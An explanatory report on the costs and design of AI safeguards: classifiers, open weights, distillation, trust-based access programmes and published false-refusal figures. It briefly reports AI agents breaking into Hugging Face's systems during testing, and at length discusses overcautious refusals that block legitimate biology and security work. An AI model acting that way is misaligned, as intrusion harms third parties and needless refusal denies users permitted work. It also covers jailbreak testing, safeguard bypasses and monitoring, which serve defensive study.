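If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), users can run the model without a safety classifier. A classifier would therefore bring the developer little safety benefit, however reliable it was. Training the model itself to refuse offers some protection, but users can retrain it.

Companies have commercial and political reasons to publish weights anyway. OpenAI has argued that the country with the most widely adopted models shapes the standards that others follow. In the formula, wide adoption is a benefit that a company gives up by keeping a model behind a filter.

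Open models also reduce the benefit of filters for companies that do use them. When Anthropic investigated the bypass that had led to Fable 5's suspension in June, it found that Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Kimi's developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, has published the weights of its K2 models, so blocking that work on Fable 5 did little to stop a determined attacker.

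The argument is much weaker for abilities that only the newest models have. A filter on those can avert harm until another developer catches up. Distillation shortens that period, and a competitor that distills the model may release its copy without adequate safeguards. Anthropic gives this as a reason for making distillation harder. With Fable 5.1, it stopped letting new API accounts both edit Claude's side of a conversation and keep the record of its earlier reasoning, which blocked one known distillation technique. This protects Anthropic's business as well as the public.

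### Safeguards that developers did pay for

Companies don't always choose the cheapest option. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all of biology blocked, rather than using narrow classifiers and accepting the risk. It also doubled its safeguards staff by taking people from other teams, whose work presumably suffered.

The decision also fits Anthropic's commercial interest, because the company said the alternative was a delay of weeks or months. The broad block mostly affected biologists, and Anthropic could start selling to everyone else immediately. The decision shows that the company would give up some revenue for safety, but it does not show that it would give up the whole launch.

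OpenAI accepted a delay after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the test. It paused some frontier training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. It also delayed parts of the development and release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, which it had judged capable of finding and exploiting unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step.

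The delay gave Anthropic a competitive advantage. It released Fable 5.1 on September 1, two days before Astra came out, and the investor Gavin Baker called the timing "quite a flex". OpenAI says its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, but the breach had made the danger public and embarrassing, which raises the share of future harm that a company expects to bear. If a developer accepted a similar delay without such an incident, that would be stronger evidence that developers will make sacrifices for very high reliability.

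OpenAI also accepted a large computing overhead for its new monitoring, about 20% according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers had a similar overhead of 23.7%, which Anthropic has since cut to about 1%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company now monitors all of Astra's public tool use for unauthorised actions, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI's monitors check for misbehaviour by the model as well as by users, so the two overheads cover different work. Still, a leading developer was evidently willing to pay for heavy monitoring when it thought the risk was high enough.

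The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Governments can also make weak safeguards expensive. The June 12 order took Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks, and the Trump administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials at first gave no details and only asked for the model to be withdrawn within 90 minutes. A company that has experienced this will add the risk of another suspension to its side of the formula, as in the last row of the first table.

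Predictable rules would be less likely than sudden suspensions to push developers into blocking harmless work. Anthropic has called for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Such regulation would suit a company that already has strict safeguards, but it would also help stop attackers and customers from moving to the least careful rival. If every competitor had to use a similar filter, lost profit in the invented example might fall from $150 million to $20 million. With the cheaper computing as well, the company would be $25 million better off.

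### Keeping the standard and lowering the price

A developer can keep customers without weakening its filter for everyone. It can fall back to a weaker answer instead of giving none, which gives users less reason to leave. It can also offer verified access, which treats people differently according to how likely they are to misuse the model.

Under the earlier rule, a developer should block a request when the chance that it is harmful exceeds about N/H, the nuisance of a false alarm divided by the damage from a missed attack. Suppose N/H is one in 100,000. If one in 10,000 anonymous requests for a certain kind of exploit is harmful, the developer should block them, but if only one in a million such requests from vetted security companies is harmful, the developer should allow those. Because the text may be identical in both cases, the classifier would need information beyond the text, such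 as who is asking, to separate them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists "trust-based access" among its possible safeguards, alongside resistance to jailbreaks and monitoring of use. OpenAI and Anthropic both now run trust-based access programmes.

| Programme | Who can join | What members get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Defensive security workers | Some Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cyber safeguards, with Mythos models to follow |
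| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Defensive security workers, after a small group of testers | Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities |

The table describes the programmes as they stood in September. In the life-sciences programme, unrelated safeguards stay in place, so a vetted biologist doesn't also get help with hacking. OpenAI had started something similar in May with *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, which widened access to its GPT-Rosalind model for vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence.

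Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version of Astra will review code for security flaws and write patches, but won't produce even a proof-of-concept exploit. Daybreak members will eventually get help with more complex work. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that Anthropic and Google also keep their most capable cybersecurity settings behind separate access, as OpenAI does.

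Verified access has drawbacks. Attackers can steal a member's account or get a job at a member company, and the damage may be greater because members face fewer checks. Verified access also shifts false positives to the admission stage, where an independent researcher, a student or a small foreign company doing legitimate work may fail to qualify. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it, though the company was working with the government to expand access.

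Extending access is also slow. Anthropic promised in June to extend Mythos 5 "soon" through a broader programme, but by September it had only just enrolled its first life scientists. In the meantime, Fable 5's safeguards hindered biologists almost as much as before. Money can also remain an obstacle after approval, which may be why OpenAI offers Daybreak Blue at half price to verified US federal, state, local and tribal government bodies.

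OpenAI applies the same idea in reverse by training Astra to refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers risky. This allows a looser filter for everyone else, but it concentrates mistakes on the same people. Someone whose account OpenAI wrongly marks as risky could be refused every day while the average refusal rate barely changes.

To catch misuse that develops over many conversations, a developer may also need to keep customers' data, which some companies won't allow for privacy reasons. Anthropic has designed a system, after consulting more than 100 customers, that stores the data on cloud infrastructure the customer controls and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. OpenAI describes automated systems that analyse the data, discard it and keep only narrow signals of abuse. Both approaches reduce the alignment tax without requiring a weaker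 filter. However, Anthropic's system gives customers the extra work of reviewing their own alerts, and a customer who is misusing the model can't be trusted to do that.

### What the three companies publish about false alarms

A company can reduce false alarms by improving its system or by letting more attacks through. Outsiders can tell which it did only if it publishes both its false alarms and its missed attacks. The published figures measure different things.

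| Company | Published evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | 85% fewer blocks on basic biology and medical questions, and about 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session, than under earlier Fable 5 safeguards | Both figures are relative to an earlier system |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Fewer unnecessary refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol, with safer handling of harmful requests | The tests leave out the separate classifiers and monitors |
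| Google, Gemini probes | 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions flagged | The study compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model |

OpenAI's comparison comes from a chart in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that plots safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Astra does better on both than its predecessors, so its improvement in safety doesn't come simply from refusing more. The chart is more informative than a refusal rate alone, but OpenAI ran its safety evaluations without the system-level safeguards the model has in public use. Anthropic's refusal figures for Fable also exclude such safeguards.

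For Astra, the missing part could be large. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, and warned that they might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate defensive work. Users of ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex may be able to review a paused action and continue, but through the API the task stops. *Path to Astra* gives no rate for any of these interruptions.

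It does report that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may overstate Astra's advantage. OpenAI explains in the system card that it built a similar set of tests from prompts designed to break its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. Half of those prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra's high scores on them are reasonable evidence that it can resist attacks beyond those it was trained on.

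The Google figures, from the probe study by Kramár and colleagues, are actual false alarm rates, so they are the most useful of the three for estimating how many people a filter would affect. But they were measured on probes in a research test and may be a poor guide to the safeguards on Google's models from late 2026.

A customer can't combine these figures to rank the three companies. Jordan's August test is closer to what a customer needs, because it gave models from all three the same harmless prompts. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each refused 26% to 29% of the FalseReject prompts, too close to favour any company. The test predates Astra and Fable 5.1, but anyone with access to those models could repeat it.
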